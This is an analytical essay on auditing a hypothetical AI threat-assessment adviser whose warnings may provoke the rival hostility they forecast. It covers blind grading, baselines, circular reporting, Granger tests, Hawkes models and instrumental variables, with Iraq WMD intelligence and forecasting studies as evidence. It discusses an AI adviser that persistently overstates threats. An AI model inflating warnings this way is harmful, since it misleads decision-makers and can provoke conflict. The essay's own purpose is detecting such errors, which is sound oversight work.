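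Acting on a prediction also removes the chance to find out whether it was wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10 per cent chance of survival. If the treatment later improved enough to save these patients, doctors would not find out, because none of them would receive it. Leaders who answer every warning with a deployment likewise never learn what B would have done if they had waited.

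*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that a model learning from past cases should give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, but this leaves it with less data. If A's leaders had acted on nearly every warning, the model would have almost nothing left to learn from.

### When a true warning looks false

A correct warning can ruin the adviser's record by preventing the event it predicted. Merton called such predictions "suicidal prophecies." Krueger and colleagues mention a system that alerts drivers to an imminent collision, which succeeds when the collision does not happen. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that when people ask an AI about future risks, they generally want this kind of self-defeating prediction.

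Sometimes no single forecast can be right. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a government imposes social distancing whenever forecasters give a wave of Covid-19 more than a 50 per cent chance, and distancing always prevents the wave. A high forecast is wrong because distancing prevents the wave, and a low one is wrong because the government does nothing and the wave comes. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon's result does not apply, because the outcome jumps when the forecast passes 50 per cent. The forecasters can still be right if they make two forecasts, one with distancing and one without.

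Now suppose B is the expansionist state of the deterrence model. It has an 80 per cent chance of attacking if A does nothing, but only a 10 per cent chance if A reinforces its border. The adviser correctly warns of an 80 per cent chance, A reinforces, and B usually does not attack. The adviser's average penalty is 0.58, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50 per cent. After ten such warnings and one attack, an auditor might conclude that the adviser had exaggerated the danger eightfold.

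Correcting this apparent exaggeration could be disastrous. If developers retrained the adviser to match the record, its forecast would be 10 per cent, and A's leaders might stop reinforcing the border. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe the same risk in medicine, where a hospital might withdraw a helpful model because its predictions became less accurate as patients did better.

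## What can an auditor compare the warnings with once the rival has reacted?

State A's auditor can check whether a warning came true (an outcome test) or whether the evidence A held at the time supported it (an evidence test). By acting on a false warning, A's leaders can make it pass the outcome test, because B then really does become more hostile. The evidence test still works, because nothing B does later can change what was in A's files when the adviser wrote the warning.

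Official inquiries into the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons used both tests. Under the terms of reference quoted in The National Archives' *Butler Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a British committee had to look for discrepancies in how the government had gathered, evaluated and used its intelligence, and between that intelligence and what inspectors found after the war. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Stinson, 2004) reported that the committee found "serious flaws".

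The American WMD Commission concluded that analysts had reasoned badly as well as reached the wrong answer. It blamed them for letting their suspicion that Iraq still had weapons become a presumption, and for not telling leaders how little evidence they had. It did not blame them for the suspicion itself, since Iraq had used chemical weapons before and had hidden programmes from inspectors. A report that Iraq might have biological weapons could therefore pass an evidence test that would fail a report claiming, on the same evidence, that it definitely had them.

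The outcome test was reliable for Iraq because believing in the weapons could not create them, and inspectors could search for them after the invasion. But inspectors who searched B's barracks today would find reservists who are there because A moved its forces.

American intelligence agencies already have a rule that suits A's auditor better. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the office that oversees them, tells analysts to make the most accurate judgements they can, given the available information and its known gaps. Analysts must also separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations, and say how a judgement differs from earlier ones. The agencies must regularly review their reports against these standards.

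A report can fail an evidence test even if the policy based on it turns out well. Jervis (2006) notes in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* that Churchill used estimates of German strength to persuade his colleagues to go on fighting in June 1940, and that those estimates were even more faulty than the later ones about Iraq.

### Forecasters who cannot change events

Comparing forecasts with outcomes works well when forecasters have little influence on events. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa by Canadian government analysts over about six years. In 94 per cent of cases, the analysts had put the event on the correct side of 50 per cent. Their average Brier penalty was 0.074, while someone who always forecast the overall frequency of events would have received 0.240. When the analysts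 erred, they were mostly too cautious.

Mandel and Barnes contrast analysts with doctors and lawyers, whose actions help decide how their cases turn out. They write that analysts do not make policy or "intervene directly". That assumption is reasonable for a small Canadian unit that wrote about distant countries, but it fails for State A, because the leaders act on the adviser's warnings and the adviser could score just as well by frightening them.

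The study also left out conditional forecasts, such as "if X happens, Y is likely", which made up 15 per cent of the judgements in the Canadian reports. An auditor of State A would need these forecasts, because a forecast of what B will do if A holds back does not depend on what A's leaders then decide.

Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct the analysts' caution by making each forecast more extreme, for example from 75 per cent to 90 per cent. This correction could be dangerous for State A. If A's leaders acted on the adviser's 75 per cent warnings and B therefore mobilised after 90 per cent of them, the correction would raise the next such warning to 90 per cent.

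Most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, according to Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, report that many people in American intelligence resist such measurement and would rather have colleagues review an analysis critically. In State A's position that preference would be reasonable, since a critical review is close to an evidence test. But reviewers need standards that work, and Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that the profession adopted its standards on the word of prominent insiders, with little testing. Some of those standards may make analysis worse. An agency could test them by checking whether the reports that reviewers rate highly also contain more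 accurate forecasts on questions where nobody acted on the forecast.

### Seven comparisons

In the earlier example, an adviser that always overstated B's hostility by 10 units drove that hostility from 10 to 19.6, and its reports rose to 29.6. The auditor wants to recover the original 10. The table shows what the auditor would learn from each of seven comparisons if it worked perfectly and only A's behaviour had changed B.

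| Comparison | Result in the example | Does it recover the original 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the first report against that day's evidence | The evidence supported 10, and the adviser reported 20 | Yes |
| Look up an assessment from before A's first response | 10 | Yes, if the adviser did not write it |
| Check the order of events | B's hostility rose by 9.6 after A moved | Only with a record of B's earlier level |
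| Match B's measures to A's new deployments | 9.6 of B's 19.6 units answer them | Yes, by subtraction |
| Find out B's own reasons | B acted because A did | No |
| Commission a separate assessment today | 19.6 | No |
| Check warnings that nobody acted on | The adviser reports 10 too much | Yes, by correcting the first report |

### Grading old reports blind

To grade an old report, the auditor assembles the evidence A had on the day the adviser wrote it. Analysts who do not know what happened next read this evidence and write down their own estimate of B's hostility. The auditor then compares their estimate with the adviser's.

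The graders need to be blind because hindsight affects even careful reviewers. Jervis, who had written a post-mortem for the CIA on its slowness to see that the Shah of Iran might fall, judged that the Iraq inquiries suffered from "excessive hindsight". People may also misremember what a vague forecast meant. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) expect a forecaster who wrote "fair chance" to remember meaning a low probability if the event did not happen and a high one if it did.

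In their method for scoring such forecasts, readers turn a report's wording into probabilities, and other people who never see the report decide whether each event happened. They tried this on 237 forecasts from 14 documents, including two American national estimates. The readers' probabilities agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70. When two raters each gave a definite answer about whether an event had occurred, they agreed 79 per cent of the time. For most of the documents, however, the readers worked years after the events and could have known the outcomes. State A could avoid some of this work by requiring its adviser to give numerical probabilities from the start.

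An auditor needs more than one person to grade the warnings. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 15 people graded 64 reports about invented intelligence problems, using a scoring guide based on the American standards. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a single grader's reliability was only 0.37. The average of three graders reached 0.61, and the average of all 15 reached 0.90. The graders were humanities postgraduates, and each problem came with all the information needed to solve it, so real reports would probably be harder to grade consistently. The experiment also left out the standard on explaining changes from earlier judgements, which matters most to an auditor looking for growing alarm.

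The evidence from before A's deployment supports an estimate of 10 for B's hostility, but the adviser reported 20. The latest evidence supports 19.6, but the adviser reported 29.6. Either comparison correctly shows that the adviser overstates B's hostility by 10 units. However, an auditor who checked only the latest report would conclude that B's true hostility was 19.6 and overlook the 9.6 units that A had induced.

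The files can mislead the graders. According to Jervis, CIA analysts who took on a new subject would start with the office's finished reports, which contained its established views, rather than reports from the field. Graders who started with the adviser's summaries would similarly inherit its alarm. Leaders may also have had evidence that never reached the file. While American analysts were writing their 2002 estimate on Iraq, reports from a very well-placed source seemed to confirm it. The analysts did not see these reports, but the officials in charge did, and became more confident.

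If someone had planted a convincing forgery in A's file, honest graders might also arrive at 20. The false warning would then pass the evidence test, and the auditor would have to ask whether anyone should have noticed the forgery. Graders who have not heard about a famous crisis can also be hard to find. The auditor could change the names and dates, or use an AI model that finished its training before the crisis, much as Li and colleagues did with the war in Iran.

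### Freezing a baseline

The auditor can also look up what A believed about B just before A first responded to the alarm. This requires a dated assessment by someone other than the adviser, since the adviser's own figure was already 20. A's response may have begun before the deployment, perhaps with extra reconnaissance flights that B noticed.

An auditor can compare a warning with earlier assessments to see when the alarm began. Before 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. In their October 2002 estimate, they judged with "high confidence" that it did. The WMD Commission traced this shift mainly to an informant code-named Curveball, whose claims appeared in almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. An auditor comparing the estimates at the time could have asked whether one informant justified such a large change.

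But a frozen assessment may have been wrong when analysts made it. In November 1990, American intelligence judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, it learned that Iraq had been much closer than almost anyone expected. An auditor who had frozen the 1990 assessment would have mistaken the corrected estimate for an inflated one. The discovery also made analysts more willing to believe the worst about Iraq for years afterwards, which biased later baselines towards overstating the threat.

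Even an accurate baseline goes out of date. Suppose a change of government in B raises its grievance from 3 to 5 while A is reacting to the false reports. B would have settled at 13.9 without the alarm, but settles at 23.5 with it. An auditor who still used 10 as the baseline would attribute 13.5 units of tension to the alarm, when it had caused only 9.6. An old assessment is therefore most useful for a crisis that develops over days or weeks, before B has had much time to change for its own reasons.

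### When B moved, and against what

Anything that B did before it could have known about A's response belongs to the exogenous tension. The auditor therefore needs to know when B decided on each measure, which may be long before the measure became visible. A missile battery that appears a week after A's deployment might have taken two years to plan.

The auditor also needs to know when B learned of A's plans. If a newspaper published the adviser's warning, or B had a spy in A's defence ministry, B could have reacted before any of A's units moved. B's measures would then look independent of the alarm even though it had caused them.

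The order of events sets only an upper limit on how much of B's hostility was a reaction to A. In the example, B's hostility rose by 9.6 units after A moved, so if B had no advance knowledge of the move, at most 9.6 units can be a reaction. But B might have taken some of the later measures anyway, as an expansionist government with its own timetable would.

The auditor can narrow this down by checking whether B's measures fit what A did. If A sends tanks to a northern valley and B digs anti-tank ditches at the end of it, B is probably responding to the tanks. If B buys landing craft for a distant coast, B probably has another purpose.

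The auditor has to match B's measures to the forces that A added because of the alarm. B's 19.6 units consist of 3 units of grievance, 7 units of response to the forces A already had, and 9.6 units of response to the forces A added. Someone who treated every measure aimed at A as induced tension would subtract 16.6 and put B's original level at 3 instead of 10, because they would also remove the 7 units that come from the older security dilemma.

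Real measures usually fit both explanations. B's reservists, for example, could defend the border or attack across it. American analysts misjudged Iraq's aluminium tubes because they asked whether the tubes could be used to enrich uranium, rather than which use they suited best. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons of mass destruction, concluded that 81-millimetre rockets best explained the purchase. An auditor should ask which explanation fits B's measures better, because almost any military measure is somewhat consistent with hostile intent.

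### B's own reasons

B's leaders know better than anyone why they called up their reserves. If A intercepts an order in which they give A's tanks as the reason for mobilising, the auditor has direct evidence of induced tension.

Public statements are weaker evidence, because an aggressor will also claim to be defending itself. But an auditor should not dismiss them automatically, as American analysts did with Iraq's true explanation of its tubes. Private statements can mislead too. In 2002 a former American ambassador went to Niger to ask about a supposed sale of uranium to Iraq. The CIA noted that the former officials who spoke to him knew their remarks might reach the American government and may have wanted to influence it.

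An order may also leave out the real reason for a decision. Amer's battle order of May 1967 cited Israeli troop concentrations, but Fawzi came to suspect other motives.

Few people may know why a rival acted as it did. According to the WMD Commission, only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to halt the nuclear programme and destroy his stocks of chemical and biological weapons. The commission thought that even if American intelligence had reached one of them, doubts would have remained. Records of the rival's secret discussions may not become available until long after the leaders who received the warnings have had to decide what to do.

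The auditor also cannot work out how hostile B would otherwise have been just from knowing why B reacted. An intercepted order could show that A's deployment caused B's call-up, but the auditor could not learn from it that B's hostility was 10 before the deployment and would have stayed at 10 without it.

### A separate assessment

A's leaders could ask a second team of people or other AI models to assess B without seeing the adviser's reports. If the team started today and judged B correctly, it would report 19.6. This would show that the adviser's 29.6 is exaggerated, but the team would rightly count B's reservists and new defences, which are real. To recover the original 10, the team would have to use only evidence from before A's deployment, or have started making its own assessments by then.

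The second team may also be biased. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. If a panel of such officials put B at 13 when the true figure was 10, the auditor would think the adviser's 20 was 7 too high rather than 10.

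Canadian analysts, by contrast, were too cautious. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts take more care when they have to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and readers, which may explain some of the difference. A government could hold its second team to account in the same way. Training may also help, since two minutes of it significantly improved the officials' judgements.

It is not yet clear who would make the best second team. Stastny and Lehner reported that a prediction market within American intelligence, in which participants trade on what they expect to happen, was more accurate than the agencies' written reports. To score the reports, five outside analysts gave their own forecasts on the same questions and then turned the reports' wording into probabilities, so their own views may have affected how they read the reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US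 intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, disputes the conclusion. Jervis proposes comparing the agencies with well-informed outsiders who have no secret information. These outsiders would know less about B than A's analysts do, but would also be less likely to have read the adviser's reports.

An independent assessment should come from a separate team that reports what it believes, even if it agrees with the adviser. A "red team", which has orders to argue against the prevailing view, is not a substitute, because colleagues can easily discount someone whose job is to disagree. Israeli intelligence used one before the Iraq war but did not find its arguments persuasive, and Jervis cites research that casts doubt on the method.

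AI models can easily produce a second opinion, but they may copy the first. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* criticises a test of AI forecasting in which some models copied prediction-market forecasts when their instructions included them. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in finding such faults, but it attributes the observation to the team that runs the test. State A would have to keep the adviser's figures out of everything the second model reads, including news stories based on them.

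### Warnings that nobody acted on

The auditor can use the outcome test on warnings that A's leaders ignored, because the leaders cannot have made those warnings come true, and then apply the result to B. Suppose the adviser put the hostility of another rival, State C, at 20, the leaders did nothing, and C's behaviour showed that the true level was 10. If the adviser exaggerates by the same 10 points about B, then B's hostility was really 10 when the adviser first reported it as 20. Subtracting 10 from the latest report of 29.6 gives only B's present level, 19.6, and not its original one.

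In May 1967, an Egyptian official could have compared the Soviet warning with two earlier ones. After both, Egypt had kept its army out of Sinai and Israel had not invaded Syria. That record would have been a reason to doubt the third warning, although Egypt may not have ignored the first one completely, since it signed its defence pact with Syria soon afterwards.

The other rival may be a poor guide to B. Leaders tend to ignore the warnings they find least convincing, so those warnings may be more exaggerated than the rest. The adviser's errors may also differ from country to country, as the models' errors did in Nemkova's test. And State C might have felt threatened too if it saw A's tanks moving towards B.

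Jervis complains that neither the intelligence on Iraq nor the inquiries into it used the comparative method. If investigators examine only a failure, they cannot tell whether the faults they find are also common in successful work. State A's auditor should therefore also grade some of the adviser's calm reports, and some warnings that proved correct without A provoking the rival.

### When every source repeats the same alarm

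Most of these comparisons depend on evidence that did not come from the adviser. But the adviser's alarm can spread to allied intelligence services, newspapers and other AI models, whose reports then appear to confirm it. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting.

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about a deal for Iraq to buy uranium from Niger. One purportedly contained the text of an agreement for 500 tons. According to The Independent, Italy's military intelligence service sent a dossier on the deal to its American and British counterparts in October 2001. In September 2002 the British government announced that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa, and in January 2003 President Bush repeated this in his State of the Union address, citing the British. A listener could have thought that the two governments had reached the same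 conclusion separately.

The documents behind the CIA's reports were forgeries. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The American embassy in Rome obtained the papers in October 2002, and State Department analysts soon doubted them, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the documents as forgeries as soon as it reviewed them. The CIA withdrew its three reports in April 2003, after the invasion began. Vincent Cannistraro, a former senior CIA official, told The Independent that the British intelligence seemed to come from the same discredited source. The British government maintained that it had other evidence.

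Claims from leaders' own speeches can also come back to them as intelligence. The historian John Prados says that officials drafting the British and American public papers on Iraq added doubtful claims about its nuclear ambitions after President Bush and Vice President Cheney mentioned them in public. The American drafters had left these claims out of an early version.

Other major intelligence services also believed that Iraq had banned weapons, which made the American view seem more reliable than it was. President Chirac of France was one of the few who doubted that Iraq had them. Jervis quotes his remark, reported by the weapons inspector Hans Blix, that intelligence services "intoxicate each other".

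Suppose State A's auditor collects estimates of B's original level from an ally, a newspaper and three AI models. Four of the estimates are 20 and one is 10, so the average is 18. If the four high estimates all derive from the adviser's first report, the auditor has only two opinions, the adviser's and the one that disagrees with it. More sources that relied on that report would make the average look more reliable without making it more accurate.

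The auditor therefore has to trace each claim back to whoever first observed or invented it, and count the origins instead of the reports. Analysts can make this easier by describing their sources, as the American standards require. If the adviser is an AI, A's government could record every document the system read before each report. That would show whether a newspaper story the adviser cites as evidence was based on the adviser's own earlier warning.

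A false source can still do harm after it is exposed if its claims stay in circulation. Before the Iraq war, the Defense Intelligence Agency knew that one of its sources was a fabricator but did not recall the source's reports. The information went into the October 2002 estimate and into Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations, which he gave almost a year after the agency had discredited the source. A government can withdraw a paper report and notify everyone who received it, but deleting a report will not remove what an AI model has already learned from it.

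## Can statistics separate induced tension from tension that was coming anyway?

State A's auditor may have years of dated records of the adviser's reports, A's deployments and B's actions. The auditor can use them to estimate statistically how strongly B reacts to A, but only if the adviser's reports have sometimes changed for reasons unrelated to B. Otherwise the records fit several explanations equally well, because A reacts to B and B may also react to A. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more records of the same kind do not solve it.

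Suppose B ignores A. B's hostility rises and falls with its own politics, and A responds to each unit of it with 0.7 units of its own. A's hostility also varies for domestic reasons, as widely as B's does. An auditor who compares the two records will find that when A's hostility is one unit higher, B's is on average 0.47 units higher, although A has no effect on B. If B does respond to each unit from A with 0.7 units, the same comparison gives 0.94 instead of 0.7, so it overstates A's effect in both cases.

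Economists often analyse such records with vector autoregressions, models in which each side's behaviour depends on the recent past of both. Kevin Grier, quoted by the economist Bellemare, points out that researchers still need assumptions from outside the data to infer causes from these models.

### Does the order of events help?

The economist Clive Granger proposed a test that uses timing. It asks whether A's past behaviour improves a forecast of B beyond what B's own past can do. In its simplest form, the auditor estimates

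B today = a + b × (B yesterday) + c × (A yesterday) + error

and checks whether c differs reliably from zero. If it does, A "Granger-causes" B. This is a statement about prediction, and a teaching slide, Columbia University's *Why social sciences are different (1)*, shows how far that can be from causation. Christmas card sales Granger-cause Christmas, because people buy the cards in advance. In the same way, if B's spies learn in April that A will deploy in May, and B mobilises at once, the test will suggest that B's mobilisation caused A's deployment.

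A hidden common cause can also look like a spiral. Maziarz (2015), in *A review of the Granger-causality fallacy*, reports that when a third factor drives two series, the Granger test tends to find causation in both directions, as it would in a spiral. Sampling too rarely can have the same effect. If A responds to B within days and B never responds to A, monthly totals may still show each responding to the other.

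Researchers have run tests of this kind on the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, with conflicting results. Jaeger and Paserman (2005), in *The Cycle of Violence?*, studied daily deaths and found that only Israel retaliated. Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher (2010), in *Both sides retaliate in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*, counted rocket attacks as well as deaths and found that both sides did. Abrahams, Berman and colleagues (2018), in *Not a Cycle of Violence*, mention another study, with different data, in which the Palestinians retaliated and Israel's actions looked unprovoked.

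The same data can give different answers depending on the model. Asali, Abu-Qarn and Beenstock reanalysed the daily deaths in *The Cycle of Violence in the Second Intifada*. The original model used the previous 14 days, and a Palestinian response as strong as the one it estimated would turn up by chance 23 per cent of the time. With only 8 days, the figure fell to 7 per cent. They say this overturns the original conclusion, though it still misses the usual 5 per cent standard. Their better evidence comes from models designed for data with many days of no deaths. In most of these, they found that both sides responded.

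Asali and colleagues also argue that such tests can sometimes show real causation, because a hidden cause that lasted for days would leave a pattern in the model's errors, and they found none. But a one-off shock need not leave a pattern. If news from abroad alarms A the same day and B a day later, A's moves will predict B's and the errors will look random, even though A has not affected B.

Slow background changes can also look like retaliation. In *Dynamic and structural features of intifada violence*, Jeliazkov and Poirier (2008) modelled whether violence occurred each day. Recent violence helped predict further violence over the whole uprising, but the link from one day to the next was generally weak once they let the level of violence differ between political periods. Haushofer and colleagues had a similar dispute with other critics, and maintained in *Reply to Golan et al* (2011) that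 shifts over time did not affect their conclusion.

Abrahams and colleagues studied Gaza between 2007 and 2014 by grouping rocket and mortar launches and Israeli airstrikes into 312 episodes, separated by at least two days of quiet. Gazan militants began 91 per cent of the episodes, and in 61 per cent only one side attacked. They concluded that counter-retaliation did not keep the conflict going. However, their count left out ground raids and blockades, so a launch in response to either would look unprovoked. State A's auditor would have the same difficulty if B were responding to something missing from the records.

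### Incidents that trigger more incidents

Seismologists use a model called a Hawkes process to describe earthquakes and their aftershocks. Incidents arrive at a background rate, and each one temporarily makes others more likely:

rate at time t = μ + n × Σ h(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate, the sum runs over all earlier incidents, and h describes how an incident's influence fades with time. The branching ratio n is the average number of further incidents each incident directly triggers.

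If two border incidents a month arise spontaneously and the branching ratio n is 0.6, those two trigger 1.2 more on average, which trigger another 0.72, and so on, for a total of 2 / (1 − 0.6), or 5 a month. Earlier incidents triggered three of the five, or 60 per cent. Filimonov and Sornette (2013) explain in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* that this share equals n if the background rate is constant and n is below 1.

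The 60 per cent is the share of incidents triggered by earlier ones, not the share caused by the adviser. One skirmish can lead to another without any adviser, and when A's leaders deploy troops because of a false report, the deployment counts as spontaneous because no earlier incident triggered it. Suppose false reports account for half an incident a month out of the two spontaneous ones. Each spontaneous incident leads to 2.5 incidents in all, counting itself, so the adviser would be responsible for 1.25 of the five incidents a month, or a quarter. The model's estimate would still be 60 per cent if false reports had started none of them.

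The branching ratio is easy to overestimate. Filimonov and Sornette joined pairs of simulated records whose true ratio was 0.5 but whose background rates differed by 40 per cent. A model that assumed a constant background estimated the ratio at 0.9. They also simulated financial trading with no triggering, in which only the level of activity changed from day to day, as it does in real markets. The estimates stayed close to 1 for almost the whole period, and a standard check of the model's fit did not reveal the error. Filimonov and Sornette were disputing another team's results, but they had set the true values in these simulations themselves.

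If a new government in B made spontaneous incidents more common, an auditor who assumed a constant background could also wrongly blame the extra incidents on a spiral. But if the auditor lets the background vary freely, it will rise whenever incidents rise and account for nearly all of them, and the estimated ratio will fall towards zero even if there is a spiral. The answer therefore depends heavily on what the auditor already believes about B's politics.

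Researchers have fitted Hawkes models to terrorist attacks and other political violence. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes a study in which the fitted values differed greatly between Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand, and warns that they may also change over time. An auditor therefore could not simply reuse a branching ratio from another rivalry. *Causal Structure Learning in Hawkes Processes with Complex Latent Confounder Networks* (2025) shows that a model can sometimes allow for hidden influences, but each one needs suitable observable stand-ins. If B announced dismissals of generals, those might serve as stand-ins for a power struggle inside its government.

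### Reports that changed for reasons unrelated to B

An auditor can rerun an AI adviser on old evidence, which isn't possible with a human adviser. To see why this matters, suppose the adviser always reports twice the evidence score, and B's later hostility is always three times the score. B might have been just as hostile without any report. Or B's own motives might account for hostility equal to the score, with each unit in the report adding one more unit. Both explanations fit every month on record.

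Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that this problem is general. If a prediction depends only on the evidence, and in a way that nothing distinguishes from the evidence's own effect, no amount of data will reveal what the prediction did. They identify three situations in which the effect can be found, as long as someone recorded the predictions:

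- The predictions contain some randomness, so that the same evidence sometimes produces different reports.
- The predictions fall into categories. If a score of 60 turns an amber rating into a red one, the auditor can compare months that scored 59 with months that scored 61. B's situation was almost the same in both, but A's leaders received different ratings.
- The predictions depend on the evidence in a more complicated way than the outcome would have done by itself. If B's hostility follows the adviser's quirks, the reports are probably influencing it.

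The last two need extra assumptions, mainly that the effects of the evidence and the report add together. Without that assumption, comparing amber and red months shows only what happens near a score of 60. The comparison also fails if worried staff raise a score of 59 to 61.

Economists call something that changes a suspected cause, and can affect the outcome only through that cause, an instrument. A software update could be one. Suppose the developers update an accurate adviser in March, and the auditor runs both versions on February's evidence. The new version reports 10 units more, and B cannot have caused the difference. If B's hostility is then 4.9 units higher after one round, the auditor can calculate

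effect of one unit in the report = 4.9 / 10 = 0.49

This is the loop gain from the worked example. Blind grading of old reports would measure how much the adviser exaggerates. With both figures, the auditor could use the earlier formula to calculate the 9.6 units of induced tension.

One update is not enough, since B might have changed for its own reasons in the same month. The timing of the updates also has to be unrelated to B, so an update doesn't qualify if the ministry rushed out a more sensitive version because B already looked dangerous. If the same software steers A's patrol drones, B may be responding to the drones instead of to anything A's leaders decided. A week-long outage could show what A's leaders do without the software's reports, but not if B's hackers caused it to hide an attack.

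Random variation between the adviser's runs may be the most useful instrument. Jensen and colleagues found that models often gave different answers to the same question, so leaders may have received an alarming report partly by luck. The auditor could run the adviser many times on each month's evidence to find months with the same chance of a red rating. Suppose that chance was 40 per cent in 20 months, and leaders received a red rating in 8 of them. B mobilised in 5 of those 8 months (63 per cent) and in 3 of the other 12 (25 per cent). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in nine. The method also assumes that staff passed on the first run each time. If they ran the adviser repeatedly when they were worried and chose the most alarming answer, luck alone would no longer determine which months got a red rating.

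Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that predictions do not affect the evidence. In State A, predictions do affect it, because this month's evidence includes reservists whom B called up after last month's report. The auditor can still hold this month's evidence fixed and estimate what one report added in the following month. To estimate how much tension built up over several years, the auditor would need a model of how each month's effect carries over into the next, and Richardson's equations have a poor record of modeling that.

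### Comparison states and deliberate randomness

If nothing changed the reports by accident, the auditor could try to build a substitute for B from a weighted mixture of other countries. Economists devised this method, called synthetic control, to estimate the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country by comparing it with a mixture of other Spanish regions.

Suppose that before the alarm, a mixture of 60 per cent of State C's hostility and 40 per cent of State D's closely followed B's. C stood at 12 and D at 7, so the mixture was 10, the same as B. C has since risen to 13 and D to 8, so the mixture is now 11, while B has risen to 20.6. The difference, 9.6, is the estimate of induced tension. Unlike a baseline from before the alarm, the mixture allows for anything that has made the whole region more hostile.

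This method does not account for changes that affected only B, such as a coup. The comparison states must also be free of the alarm's effects. If C armed in response to A's deployment, the mixture would rise too far and the estimate of induced tension would be too low. Few countries resemble B closely enough for the auditor to be confident that the match would have continued without the alarm.

A's government could also deliberately vary whether officials see the adviser's assessment. This would be reckless in a crisis, but possible for routine decisions such as whether to send an extra patrol boat to a disputed fishing ground. Officials would see the assessment for a randomly chosen half of these decisions and make the rest without it, so nobody would need to invent a false warning. Suppose B sends its coastguard after 30 of the 50 decisions made with the assessment and 20 of the 50 made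 without it. The difference is 20 percentage points, but with so few decisions the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 39 points.

Results from fishing grounds may not apply to a mobilisation, especially if B has the kind of threshold for retaliation that Lebovic looked for in the superpowers. Exercises would be a safer way to measure how strongly A reacts to the adviser. Officials could give some officers an accurate report and others an inflated one, then compare their orders, though B's reaction would still be unknown.

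Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested their conditions on American census records with simulated effects of predictions added. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention a real application to a system that warns schools which pupils may drop out. Neither involved threat assessments, though a government that had tried these methods on its own adviser would have good reason to keep the results secret.

### When no percentage exists

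Even with perfect data, it may be impossible to divide an event between two causes. Suppose B mobilises only if the total pressure on it exceeds 15, and it faces exogenous pressure of 10 and induced pressure of 10. B mobilises, but would not have done so under either pressure alone. The table compares this case with other combinations that also lead B to mobilise.

| Exogenous pressure | Induced pressure | Would B mobilise under exogenous pressure alone? | Would B mobilise under induced pressure alone? |
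|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | No | No |
| 16 | 4 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 16 | No | Yes |
| 16 | 16 | Yes | Yes |

When both pressures are 10, each is necessary. If we blame each one for everything that would not have happened without it, we assign 100 per cent to the alarm and another 100 per cent to the older tension. When both are 16, neither is necessary, so by the same rule we assign nothing to either.

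The auditor could split the blame by convention. One common rule averages over the two orders in which the pressures might have arrived, and gives each of them half. It would also give each half if the exogenous pressure were 14 and the induced pressure 2, so it does not measure how much either contributed. The evidence does not favour this rule over any other.

The auditor can still say whether B would have mobilised without the alarm. In the case of 10 and 10, B would not have, so the mobilisation counts as induced, even though the same alarm would have been harmless against a calmer rival. The 1967 war may have been similar. If it required both the Soviet report and the earlier hostility, historians cannot determine what percentage of the war the report caused, even with more archival evidence.

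A percentage makes sense for a large number of cases. If B mobilises in 60 per cent of months with an alarm and would have mobilised in 20 per cent of those months without it, then the alarms induced two-thirds of the mobilisations that occurred, provided they never prevented one. The auditor would still not know which mobilisations were induced.

### Few cases, patchy records and a rival who looks ahead

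A government may face only a few serious alarms in a decade, far fewer than these methods need. Data on other rivals would add cases, but using that data requires assuming that those rivals react as B does.

Secrecy limits who can do the work. Outside researchers are unlikely to have the adviser's reports, and A's own auditor will seldom have B's orders. That auditor also needs each report as leaders saw it, the evidence behind it and a working copy of the version of the adviser that wrote it, which the developers may have deleted.

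Many researchers therefore rely on event data from news reports, which have their own biases. Extra coverage of a border already in the news can inflate the number of recorded incidents, just as extra satellite passes inflated the truck sightings in the earlier example. Abrahams and colleagues also used reports by an Israeli think tank that linked some attacks to earlier provocations. The think tank classed 85.8 per cent of Israeli airstrikes as reprisals, but only 4.0 per cent of Palestinian launches. Abrahams and colleagues suspect that the think tank followed Israeli sources more closely, so an auditor who took its labels at face value could overestimate the difference in how often the two sides retaliate.

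Reporting events in batches can also make independent events look as if they triggered one another. Filimonov and Sornette simulated independent events that a recording system grouped into one-second batches, then analysed them as if the times were accurate to a millisecond. The estimated branching ratio was about 0.86, although no event had triggered another. A weekly news summary could bunch border incidents together in the same way.

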